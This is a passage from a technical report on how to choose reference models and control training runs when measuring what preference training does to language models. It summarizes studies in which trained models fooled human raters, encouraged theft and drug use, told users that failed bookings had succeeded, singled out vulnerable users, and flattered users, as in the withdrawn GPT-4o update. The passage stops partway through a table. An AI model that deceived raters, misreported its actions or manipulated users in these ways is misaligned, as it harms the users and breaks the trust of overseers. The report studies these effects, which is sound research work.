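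The re-examination has other limits. It tested a corrected version of only one of the three set-ups, partly because each run took about three days on eight A100 processors. It also collected no new human ratings, and the false positive rate might have risen in the corrected run too, because a model can answer more questions correctly and still defend its remaining mistakes more persuasively. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In a forum version of the critique (2025), they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect.

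In a reply included in the forum version, Wen and colleagues say they built flaws into the reward models on purpose, to simulate flawed human supervision, but never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. They argue that real raters can't check every answer against a long text in limited time, so a reward model that doesn't see the text is a realistic stand-in. They also say that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

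Flawed supervision is realistic, but this version is extreme. The study's raters could look up a quotation in the passage, even in three minutes, but the reward model couldn't. The argument also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, and it doesn't address the checkpoint's preference for B. The human ratings still show that these trained models' mistakes fooled people more often than the checkpoint's did. But they are much weaker evidence about RLHF in general, because in the reading task the model had little chance of earning approval by being right.

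### Checks before raters see the reference model

Researchers can find most of these faults before hiring raters. They can start by inspecting the text that the model actually receives after the software has shortened it. Chandna and colleagues did this for the programming task by adding a marker to the end of each problem and counting how often it remained. For questions about a document, someone also has to judge whether the remaining text contains the answer. A strong language model can help if it can do the task itself. GPT-4o, for example, picked the right answer for 92–95% of the questions when it had the full story. Researchers should also inspect the reward model's input and justify any difference between it and what the raters will see.

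The reference model should also do better than guessing. With 250 two-option questions, a score of 52% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is indistinguishable from chance. Researchers can then remove the document and test the model again. If the score stays the same, the model isn't using the document, however accurate it is.

Swapping the order of the options would expose a preference for one letter. A model that understands the question should usually choose the same option in its new position. If a model answers B 88.5% of the time in each order, it must choose B both times, and therefore a different option each time, on at least 77% of questions.

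People need to judge coherence, but only on a small sample. Readers who don't know the right answers could look at wrong responses from both models and mark whether each argument supports its answer. They could also note responses that stop before reaching an answer. If the reference model does much worse, a rise in the false positive rate will partly reflect that preference training fixed these faults. Dropping the incoherent responses could bias the comparison, as it can with a base model.

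Researchers should also check that training could have made the model more accurate. A short run with correctness as the reward, like the one Wen and colleagues did, tests this without raters. Their reading checkpoint passed, perhaps because some shortened stories still contained the answer or the wording of the options gave it away, so this check can't replace the others. Researchers should also test whether the reward model scores the reference model's right responses higher than its wrong ones. If it doesn't, preference optimization won't systematically favor correct answers.

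When a checkpoint fails, researchers should repair the SFT stage and rerun preference optimization from the new checkpoint. Using a better SFT model only as the reference would leave the fault in the trained model, which started from the old weights. The repaired checkpoint shouldn't be very accurate for this kind of study, because at 90% accuracy, 250 questions would yield only 25 wrong answers, and the margin of error on the false positive rate would be about 20 points. Hard questions are a better source of mistakes than missing text, because a model can still learn to answer a hard question correctly when it has all the information.

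## What is measured when the reference is a chat model or another RLHF run?

A released chat model rarely has the faults that spoiled the reading study. It usually answers coherently and does better than chance, and researchers can often download it or pay for access. But it has already been through preference optimization, so comparing it with a later model measures the effect of further or different optimization. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the original preference training, because both models share it.

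Suppose a developer trains an SFT checkpoint on reward $r_1$ with KL weight $\beta_1$. A researcher then trains the resulting chat model on reward $r_2$ with weight $\beta_2$, using the chat model as the reference policy. Write $\Delta r_i$ for $r_i(x,a) - r_i(x,b)$, the difference in reward between two responses. At the exact solutions, the final model's log-odds are

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid x)}{\pi_2(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{\Delta r_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{\Delta r_2}{\beta_2}.$$

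Subtracting the chat model's log-odds leaves only the last term. If that term is close to zero for flattering responses, the new reward adds little flattery, but $r_1$ may already have added a lot.

### Ceilings and floors

If the reference is a chat model that already exploits raters, the false positive rate also has little room to rise. In an invented example, raters judge 200 wrong answers from each of three models. One mistake in ten is so obvious that no wording could hide it, so the false positive rate can't exceed 90%, which is the rate the final model reaches.

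| Reference model | False positive rate before | After | Rise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 40% | 90% | 50 points | 42 to 58 points |
| Released chat model | 85% | 90% | 5 points | −1 to 11 points |

With the chat model as the reference, the study finds no clear effect, even though the new training exploited raters as fully as possible. To get an interval that excludes zero, the researchers would need about 335 wrong answers from each model instead of 200. A null result from a reference this close to the ceiling is therefore poor evidence that the new training is harmless. Using harder test questions helps, and so does measuring an outcome with more than two levels, such as how strongly the model endorses a false claim.

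The same chat model can be near the ceiling on one outcome and near the floor on another. For example, developers train chat models not to encourage drug use, so a measure of that behavior starts near the floor and can rise across almost the whole scale.

### Training a chat model on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) encountered both situations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already safety-trained. They wanted to know what happens when a developer further trains such a model on ratings from its users, who may reward different things than paid raters do.

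The study used four kinds of scenarios. In one, users talk to a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit. In another, users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails and they can't see the error. The other two involve advice about a risky action and political questions from users with evident opinions. Language models played the users and rated the responses from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did this for the advice scenarios, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself did it for the rest.

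In each round, the researchers labeled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained on these with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each response rather than pairs of responses. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, and used the checkpoint with the highest reward as the "after" model.

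Before training, the chat model behaved almost faultlessly, apart from some of its advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds it was encouraging theft and drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It already agreed with users on political questions at a high rate, but that rate still rose, and the model came to endorse even the most extreme views. Because the rate started high, its increase probably understates the change in behavior.

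These results show that safety training didn't prevent a model from learning to exploit this kind of feedback, but not what Meta's own preference training had done. An SFT checkpoint without safety training might have started with more harmful behavior and shown a smaller increase, even if it reached the same final level. The use of simulated users is another limitation. The researchers did find similar increases with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

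In further runs of the therapy scenario, only some users rewarded harmful responses. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from notes about their character and behaved well with everyone else. An average over all users would hide this almost completely. If the rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 100% for the vulnerable 2% and stayed at 0% for the others, the overall rate would rise by only 2 percentage points.

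Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't detect the effects of the training either. Many of the trained models scored about the same as the original chat model, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable. The benchmark prompts probably lacked the cues that triggered the behavior. A comparison with a chat model can therefore show no difference because the test covers the wrong situations, as well as because of a ceiling effect.

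### Two kinds of "base" in a persuasion study

An intervention's effect can depend on whether the reference model has already had a developer's full post-training. The best evidence for this is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments in which language models argued for a political position. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion, on a 0–100 scale, between people the models tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

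To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. The paper classifies this as post-training, but it is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights.

The paper calls the models without this addition "base", a term that covers two different references. For Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, it means models the researchers had fine-tuned on 100,000 general conversations, which this report calls SFT checkpoints. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it means the chat model as its developer released it.

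Choosing replies with the reward model made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. For the released chat models, the change was −0.08 points in one study and +0.80 in another, with a weighted average of +0.63. A researcher with access only to released models could have concluded that selecting replies for persuasion has little effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that released chat models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A general limit on how far people can be persuaded is a less likely explanation, because the most persuasive conditions moved opinions by 15.9 points, well above the released models' average. The developers' own training may also have already taught these models some of what the reward model favors. Choosing replies with the reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation in the Llama models but only about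 0.32 in the released models of the third study. The comparison is imperfect because replies in that study were chosen from 20 candidates instead of 12.

The researchers also used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of the claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
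| Llama 3.1 with the reward model, against without | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Llama 3.1 with more SFT on persuasive conversations, against without | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

The loss of accuracy may be a side effect of making more factual claims, rather than a sign that the models persuaded people by misleading them. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points but its persuasiveness didn't increase. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

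The GPT-4o comparison is between two chat models. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. That is reasonable, but the 3.50-point difference includes the effects of any changes OpenAI made to SFT between August and March, as well as any changes to preference optimization.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

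A month after that March version, OpenAI released another update to GPT-4o. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The reference here was the version that ChatGPT users already had.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good before the launch, and that the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update. The A/B test was a before-and-after study with approval as its main outcome, so exploiting users would have counted in the update's favor.

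OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The later account lists several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

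For example, suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in favor of flattery. The flattering response still scores 0.6 points lower with one change and 0.2 lower with two, but it scores 0.2 higher with all three. Testing each change alone against the deployed version wouldn't reveal this reversal. Removing one change at a time from the combined update would show which changes the reversal depended on.

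OpenAI published no sycophancy rate for either version, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the increase was. OpenAI also does not say whether the update's training started from the deployed version. It says that each update involves new post-training, including SFT, so the two versions may have had different SFT checkpoints.

The deployed version may have been sycophantic too. By March 2025, before the April update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails about conversations in which users felt understood like never before, according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. This is only weak evidence. The version that OpenAI restored was probably the March one, which had made far fewer accurate claims than the August version in the persuasion study. Returning to the reference undid the latest change, but not necessarily earlier ones.

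### Two runs from one checkpoint

Researchers who can train models themselves have a cleaner option, which is to compare two RLHF runs that start from one checkpoint and differ only in their reward. If both runs also use that checkpoint as the reference policy with the same $\beta$, then at the exact solutions

$$\log\frac{\pi_A(a \mid x)}{\pi_A(b \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_B(a \mid x)}{\pi_B(b \mid x)} = \frac{\Delta r_A - \Delta r_B}{\beta}.$$

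When two RLHF runs start from the same checkpoint, comparing them cancels out what they share from that checkpoint, including any habits it inherited from other chat models. It also cancels out anything that both rewards favor equally, so it measures less of what training changed than a comparison with the checkpoint does.

Suppose an SFT checkpoint has a sycophancy rate of 30%. A run that rewards human approval raises the rate to 50%, and a run that rewards true correctness raises it to 36%. Training on approval added 20 points, but only 14 of those points come from rewarding approval instead of correctness. The other 6 appeared under either reward, perhaps because both runs used the same prompts. A developer choosing between the two rewards needs the 14-point figure, while someone measuring how RLHF changed the model needs the 20-point one.

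If two RLHF runs use similar rewards, the difference between them can be close to zero even if both runs have a large effect. In the reading study by Wen and colleagues, the false positive rate rose by about 24 points with either reward, so a researcher who compared the two runs only with each other would miss the harm in both.

Giving both runs the same settings doesn't guarantee the same amount of optimization. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving $\beta$, so a reward with a wider range of scores can push the model further from its starting checkpoint. Researchers can put the rewards on a common scale, or compare the runs at the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. They should also repeat each run with different random seeds, because even runs with the same reward can differ.

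The outcome measure needs to be broad enough to detect one bad behavior replacing another. Williams and colleagues repeated their training from the same chat model, but had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful. In the booking scenario, the filter could stop the model from learning to lie about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to make the trip. A comparison that counted only lies would have made the filter look successful.

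Other runs included preference data meant to make models safer. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy scenario. It did improve scores on the public benchmarks, so a comparison based on those scores would again have been misleading.

### Models from different developers

Two chat models from different developers usually differ in pretraining, SFT data, preference data, reward and training algorithm all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.05. This 2.7-point gap is a difference between whole products, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's reward favored persuasion more than xAI's did.

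In the same study, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute among models the researchers had given the same SFT. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated increase was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Pretraining compute may matter just as much for these models, but their post-training varied too much for the researchers to tell.

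The same model can score differently in different studies. When prompted to use information, GPT-4.5 made accurate claims 56% of the time in the second study and 72% in the third. This 16-point gap is larger than the 12.53-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, which were compared within a single study. Comparing one developer's published score with another's is therefore risky unless both models were tested in the same study.

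### Deciding whether to release an update

The deployed chat model is the right reference when a developer has to decide whether to replace it. Users will get all the changes at once, so the developer needs to measure their combined effect. An SFT checkpoint is the wrong reference here because the developer isn't considering deploying it. Similarly, the released model is the right reference for a company that fine-tunes it and wants to know whether that training has made it worse.

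Developers already choose references this way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, lists GPT-4o as the predecessor of gpt-5-main and o3 as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists.

Reports that compare a new model with an earlier chat model need to give absolute rates. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it compared the new version with the one from August 15 and said that its work on sensitive conversations had made responses that fell short of the desired behavior 65–80% less frequent. An 80% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%, and a developer can more easily report a large reduction if the reference model is worse.

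A reference that changes with every release can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a developer approves any update whose sycophancy rate is no more than 3 points above the previous version's. Five updates could then raise the rate from 20% to 35% even though each one passed the test. GPT-4o had five major updates in about its first year. To catch this, a developer can keep one old version as a second reference and run it on the same questions each time, or set a maximum rate that no update may exceed.

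## Which extra training runs separate the preference signal from further training?

Even a comparison with the parent SFT checkpoint measures the combined effect of everything in the preference stage, which consists of the prompts, the response text, the extra gradient steps, the contrast between two responses, and the labels that mark one of them as better. No choice of reference model can separate these parts, because they all come between the same two checkpoints. Separating them takes more training runs from the same SFT checkpoint, each changing or leaving out one part.

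### Training on the chosen responses alone

SFT on the chosen responses uses the same prompts and number of examples as DPO but leaves out the rejected responses. If this run changes the outcome as much as DPO does, comparing the chosen responses with rejected ones wasn't necessary for the change, which may be ordinary imitation of whoever wrote the chosen responses.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, used this control and several others to find out why OLMo 3 7B becomes more sycophantic during DPO. They took 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. After the model's correct answer, the user objected without naming another answer, in one of 11 ways that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook disagreed. The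 sycophancy rate, which is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer, was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR barely changed it.

OLMo 3's DPO data contain about 260,000 pairs. Nearly half come from delta learning, in which a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) writes every chosen response and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained new models on parts of this data. They also tried six objections that do name a wrong answer.

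| Model | Sycophancy rate, no alternative named | Sycophancy rate, wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT checkpoint | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Released DPO checkpoint | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| SFT on the chosen responses only | 21.3% | 98.2% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same pairs with reversed labels | 0.6% | 81.7% |

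The chosen-only run raised the rate by 8.8 points, compared with 19.1 for the released DPO checkpoint. Imitation and further training seem to account for less than half of the rise, though the comparison is inexact because the chosen-only run used five times DPO's learning rate. Blank and colleagues also tried six other objectives that learn from good and bad responses, including KTO and SimPO, and all six raised the rate at least as much as DPO. SimPO has no reference policy, so the effect doesn't require one.

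The trained model also became more sycophantic than either of its teachers. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%, but OLMo 3 gave way in 38.1% after DPO on their responses. The DPO objective suggests a reason. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log p_C(y \mid x) - \log p_R(y \mid x).$$

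This reward is high for anything $C$ does much more often than $R$, even if $C$ rarely does it. Qwen3-32B gives way about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so DPO can push a student to give way more often than Qwen3-32B itself does.

### Reversing the labels

Reversing the labels changes only which response the training favors. The prompts, both sets of responses and the number of steps stay the same. Bhatia and colleagues similarly made supportive responses the chosen ones in one run and the rejected ones in another. In the OLMo 3 experiment, training on the delta-learning pairs with their original labels produced a sycophancy rate of 35% according to the paper's main text (38.1% in its detailed results). Training with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%, and since everything else was the same, the labels must explain the difference.

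The effect of the rest of the stage is harder to determine. If reversing the labels only flipped the sign of their effect, the average of the two changes would be the effect of everything else. The changes from the SFT checkpoint were +25.6 and −11.9 points, which average +6.9. In log-odds they were +1.46 and −3.16, which average −0.85. The labels have a large effect on either scale, but the sign of the remaining effect depends on the scale, partly because a rate that starts at 12.5% can fall by at most 12.5 points.

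Reversed labels also train OLMo 3 to prefer the responses of a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, in part because the model often reached the length limit before giving a letter. It resisted pressure mainly when the user named no alternative, and still gave way in 82% of cases when the user named a wrong answer. Qwen3-0.6B behaves similarly, giving way in 0.6% of cases without a named alternative and 59% with one. The reversed run may therefore have taught OLMo 3 to repeat its answer unless the user suggests another.

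Weak and strong teachers differ in many ways, and the labels could convey any of these differences. Blank and colleagues think they convey the difference in sycophancy. They trained 15 more models on responses from different pairs of teachers and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's sycophancy rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$). But the more accurate teacher was usually also the more sycophantic one. The gap between the teachers' MMLU scores, calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix, predicts the student's rate about equally well ($R^2$ of about 0.80 across 16 pairs).

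For some pairs of teachers, the gap in accuracy and the gap in sycophancy predict different results, but the results don't all favor the same explanation. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet preferring its responses raised the student's rate to 24.5%, which fits the gap in accuracy better. The larger OLMo 2 teacher is more accurate and much less sycophantic than the smaller one. Preferring the larger teacher's responses gave a rate of 11.9%, and preferring the smaller teacher's gave 17.9%, as the gap in sycophancy predicts. A cleaner test would use two teachers of equal accuracy that differ in how often they give way.

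Reading the preference data would probably not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's activations most resembled the change during DPO didn't lower the sycophancy rate.

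### New responses to the same prompts

Keeping the prompts and replacing the responses tests whether the prompts cause the change. In Tülu 3 8B, the sycophancy rate was 11.4% for the SFT checkpoint and 7.0% for the released DPO checkpoint. Blank and colleagues then reran DPO from the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The rate rose to 27.0%, so neither the prompts nor the use of DPO determines whether sycophancy goes up or down in this lineage.

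The reversal holds only for objections that name no alternative. When the user named a wrong answer, the rate at which the model gave way fell from 71.4% to 61.2% in the released checkpoint and to 59.7% in the retrained one. OLMo 3 shows no rise from SFT to DPO on these objections either, but its SFT checkpoint already gave way 97.5% of the time. The conclusion therefore depends as much on the choice of objection as on the choice of control.

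### Shuffled labels and random rewards

A researcher can also remove the information from the labels by flipping a coin for each pair. If $h$ is DPO's implicit reward for one response minus that for the other, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-h).$$

The expected loss on shuffled labels is smallest when $h = 0$, where the model keeps the reference policy's relative preference between the two responses. Any change that remains after training on these labels comes from noise or from side effects of further optimization. This run doesn't replace the chosen-only control, because the updates toward the two responses cancel and so barely train the model to imitate either. Over several epochs, the model may also memorize the arbitrary labels.

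For PPO or GRPO, the simplest equivalent is to give each response a random reward. Fitting a reward model to shuffled labels is a weaker control, because even a reward model trained on noise gives consistent scores. By chance, it may give higher scores to long responses or to responses with some other feature, which training can then reinforce.

The best-known results with random rewards come from RLVR, not preference training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones, so only 7.7 points of the gain depended on rewarding right answers. Without the random-reward run, a before-and-after study would have credited all 29.1 points to the correct rewards. Both gains would be smaller if measured from the higher starting score that Chandak and colleagues cite. Random rewards often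 failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

Random rewards should push a response down as often as up, so researchers have disagreed about why they help. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes any further gain from an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Some downward pushes on it are therefore clipped while upward ones never are, so training favors what the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this included reasoning through a problem by writing code without running it, which rose from 65% to over 90% of responses.

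Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contaminated test data instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly reduced accuracy. They also attribute much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 to the chat template's effect on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorization in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo.

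Other results fit neither explanation well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains, and that more accurate models benefit because fewer of their responses are mistakes that a random reward could reinforce.

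*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that last idea on synthetic arithmetic problems. The study trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Both models were rewarded for the same mistakes, so the quality of the responses can't explain why the later one gained more. Contamination is also unlikely to explain the gains, because the problems were newly generated.

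*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, considers the cause an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Researchers can use a random-reward run as a control without knowing the cause, but they must start it from the same checkpoint as the main run, since the effect varies so much between models, and repeat it many times. In one group of 16 runs by Mao and colleagues, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. None of this research measured sycophancy or human approval, so it can't be used to estimate how much random rewards would change either.

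### A reward for length alone

To find out how much of RLHF's improvement could come from longer answers, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on fine-tuned Llama-7B models, first with an ordinary reward model and then with the reward

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when a response has the target length $L$. They set $L$ between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. As a control without training, they drew eight responses from the SFT checkpoint and kept the longest. Language models acting as judges then compared the results with the SFT checkpoint's ordinary responses.

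| Preference data | Win rate, PPO with the reward model | Win rate, PPO with the length reward | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (synthetic labels) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, the length reward produced three quarters of the reward model's gain over 50%, the score expected if two models are equally good. On the other two datasets, it did slightly better than the reward model. A researcher who compared only the PPO model with its SFT checkpoint could easily have taken these gains as evidence that the model had learned what people value in an answer.

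However, length alone doesn't explain the judges' verdicts. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while those from the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length must have changed something else. When Singhal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the length-trained model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. They suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by adding detail.

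These results come from the open RLHF methods of 2023, and the share of the gain that length reproduces could be very different for current models. The reward model for WebGPT picked the preferred response in only 61.5% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and the automatic judges may have favored length themselves. A length-only reward would still be a useful control in a study of rater exploitation. If it raised the false positive rate as much as training on approval did, longer arguments would be enough to explain why raters missed more mistakes.

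### Changing the order of the stages

When a developer runs SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, the model may barely change during GRPO. This could be because GRPO has little effect on the measured outcome, or because DPO left a model that GRPO could no longer change much. A single sequence can't distinguish these explanations, because GRPO always starts from the model DPO produced.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO, in either order. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%. The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first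 group's, out of those that match either group's. Training amplifies an imbalance if, for example, data that favor the first group 70% of the time produce an agreement score above 0.7.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. In these runs, every stage before the last used balanced data, so the last stage usually started from a model with no strong lean. Even so, amplification was weakest when GRPO followed DPO and remained strong when DPO followed GRPO. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers hardly vary, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

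In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make eleven starting models from Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT could bring any of them to 0.5 with data that were 40–60% Democratic, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. Someone who examined only the final models might blame DPO for a political lean that came from SFT.

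Comparing each model with its parent would avoid that mistake, but two models with the same agreement score can still differ because of their training history, and a study that measures only the score would miss this. The researchers told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after each stage switched answers on 58% of the questions where they had given their own side's answer. Among models that were neutral at the end, those that had leaned Republican after the first stage switched on only 7%, and those that had leaned Democratic switched on only 5%.

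Every path in this design begins with SFT, because the untrained base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions and the researchers didn't regard those answers as opinions. The study therefore can't show how SFT changed the base models' opinions. GRPO rewarded answers that matched the assigned group rather than answers that human raters liked, so the effect of stage order could differ in ordinary RLHF.

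### Which run rules out which cause

Each control rules out a cause only if it gives a particular result. The table includes the run from Wen and colleagues' study that used correctness as the reward. All the runs should start from the main run's SFT checkpoint. "The effect" means the change that the main run produced.

| Extra run | What it changes | Result to look for | Cause ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
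| SFT on the chosen responses | Removes the rejected responses and the contrast | Much smaller effect | Imitation of the chosen text and further training as the full explanation |
| Reversed labels | Favors the other response in each pair | Effect in the opposite direction | Prompts, response text and extra steps as the main cause |
| Shuffled labels or random rewards, repeated many times | Removes the information about which response is better | Little or no effect | Further optimization by itself |
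| Reward for length alone | Removes every preference except length | Much smaller effect | Length as the full explanation |
| Reward for correctness | Replaces approval with an answer key | Much smaller effect | Reinforcement learning on these prompts, whatever the reward |
| New responses to the same prompts | Changes who wrote the pairs | Different size or sign | Prompts and starting checkpoint as the full explanation |
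| Different order of stages | Changes what the stage inherits | Same effect in each position | Dependence on the stages tested before it |

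## How does best-of-n sampling match the amount of optimization?

Unlike these controls, best-of-n sampling doesn't involve training another model. For each prompt, a researcher draws $n$ responses independently from a starting model, usually the SFT checkpoint, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Because the weights stay the same, gradient steps and imitation of other models' text can't affect the result. Best-of-n only returns responses that the starting model could have written in a single draw. If the selected responses fool raters more often than single draws do, then selecting among the starting model's own responses by reward-model score is enough to cause the effect.

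If PPO fools raters even more often than best-of-n sampling with the same reward model, the training may have added something that selection can't, or PPO may just have optimized harder. To tell these apart, researchers need to choose $n$ so that best-of-n optimizes about as hard as PPO did.

However researchers choose $n$, they can compare a PPO model's rate of flattery with the highest rate best-of-n could reach. Best-of-n can return a flattering response only when at least one of the $n$ draws is flattering. If the starting model flatters the user in a share $p$ of its responses, the best-of-n rate therefore can't exceed $1-(1-p)^n$, whatever the reward model prefers. When $p$ is 2%, this limit is 8% for $n=4$ and 28% for $n=16$. A PPO model that starts from the same checkpoint and flatters users 40% of the time does so more often than best-of-16 could with any reward model.

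### How far selection moves the model

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that two responses never tie. If a researcher draws $n$ responses to a prompt and then one more, each of the $n+1$ responses is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra response therefore has the highest score with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the best of the first $n$ outscores it with probability $n/(n+1)$.

The KL divergence from the starting model follows from a similar argument. Let $u$ be a response's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher. For single draws, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a quantile below $t$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $t^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence from the uniform distribution is

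$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| $n$ | Chance of outscoring a single draw | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 nats |
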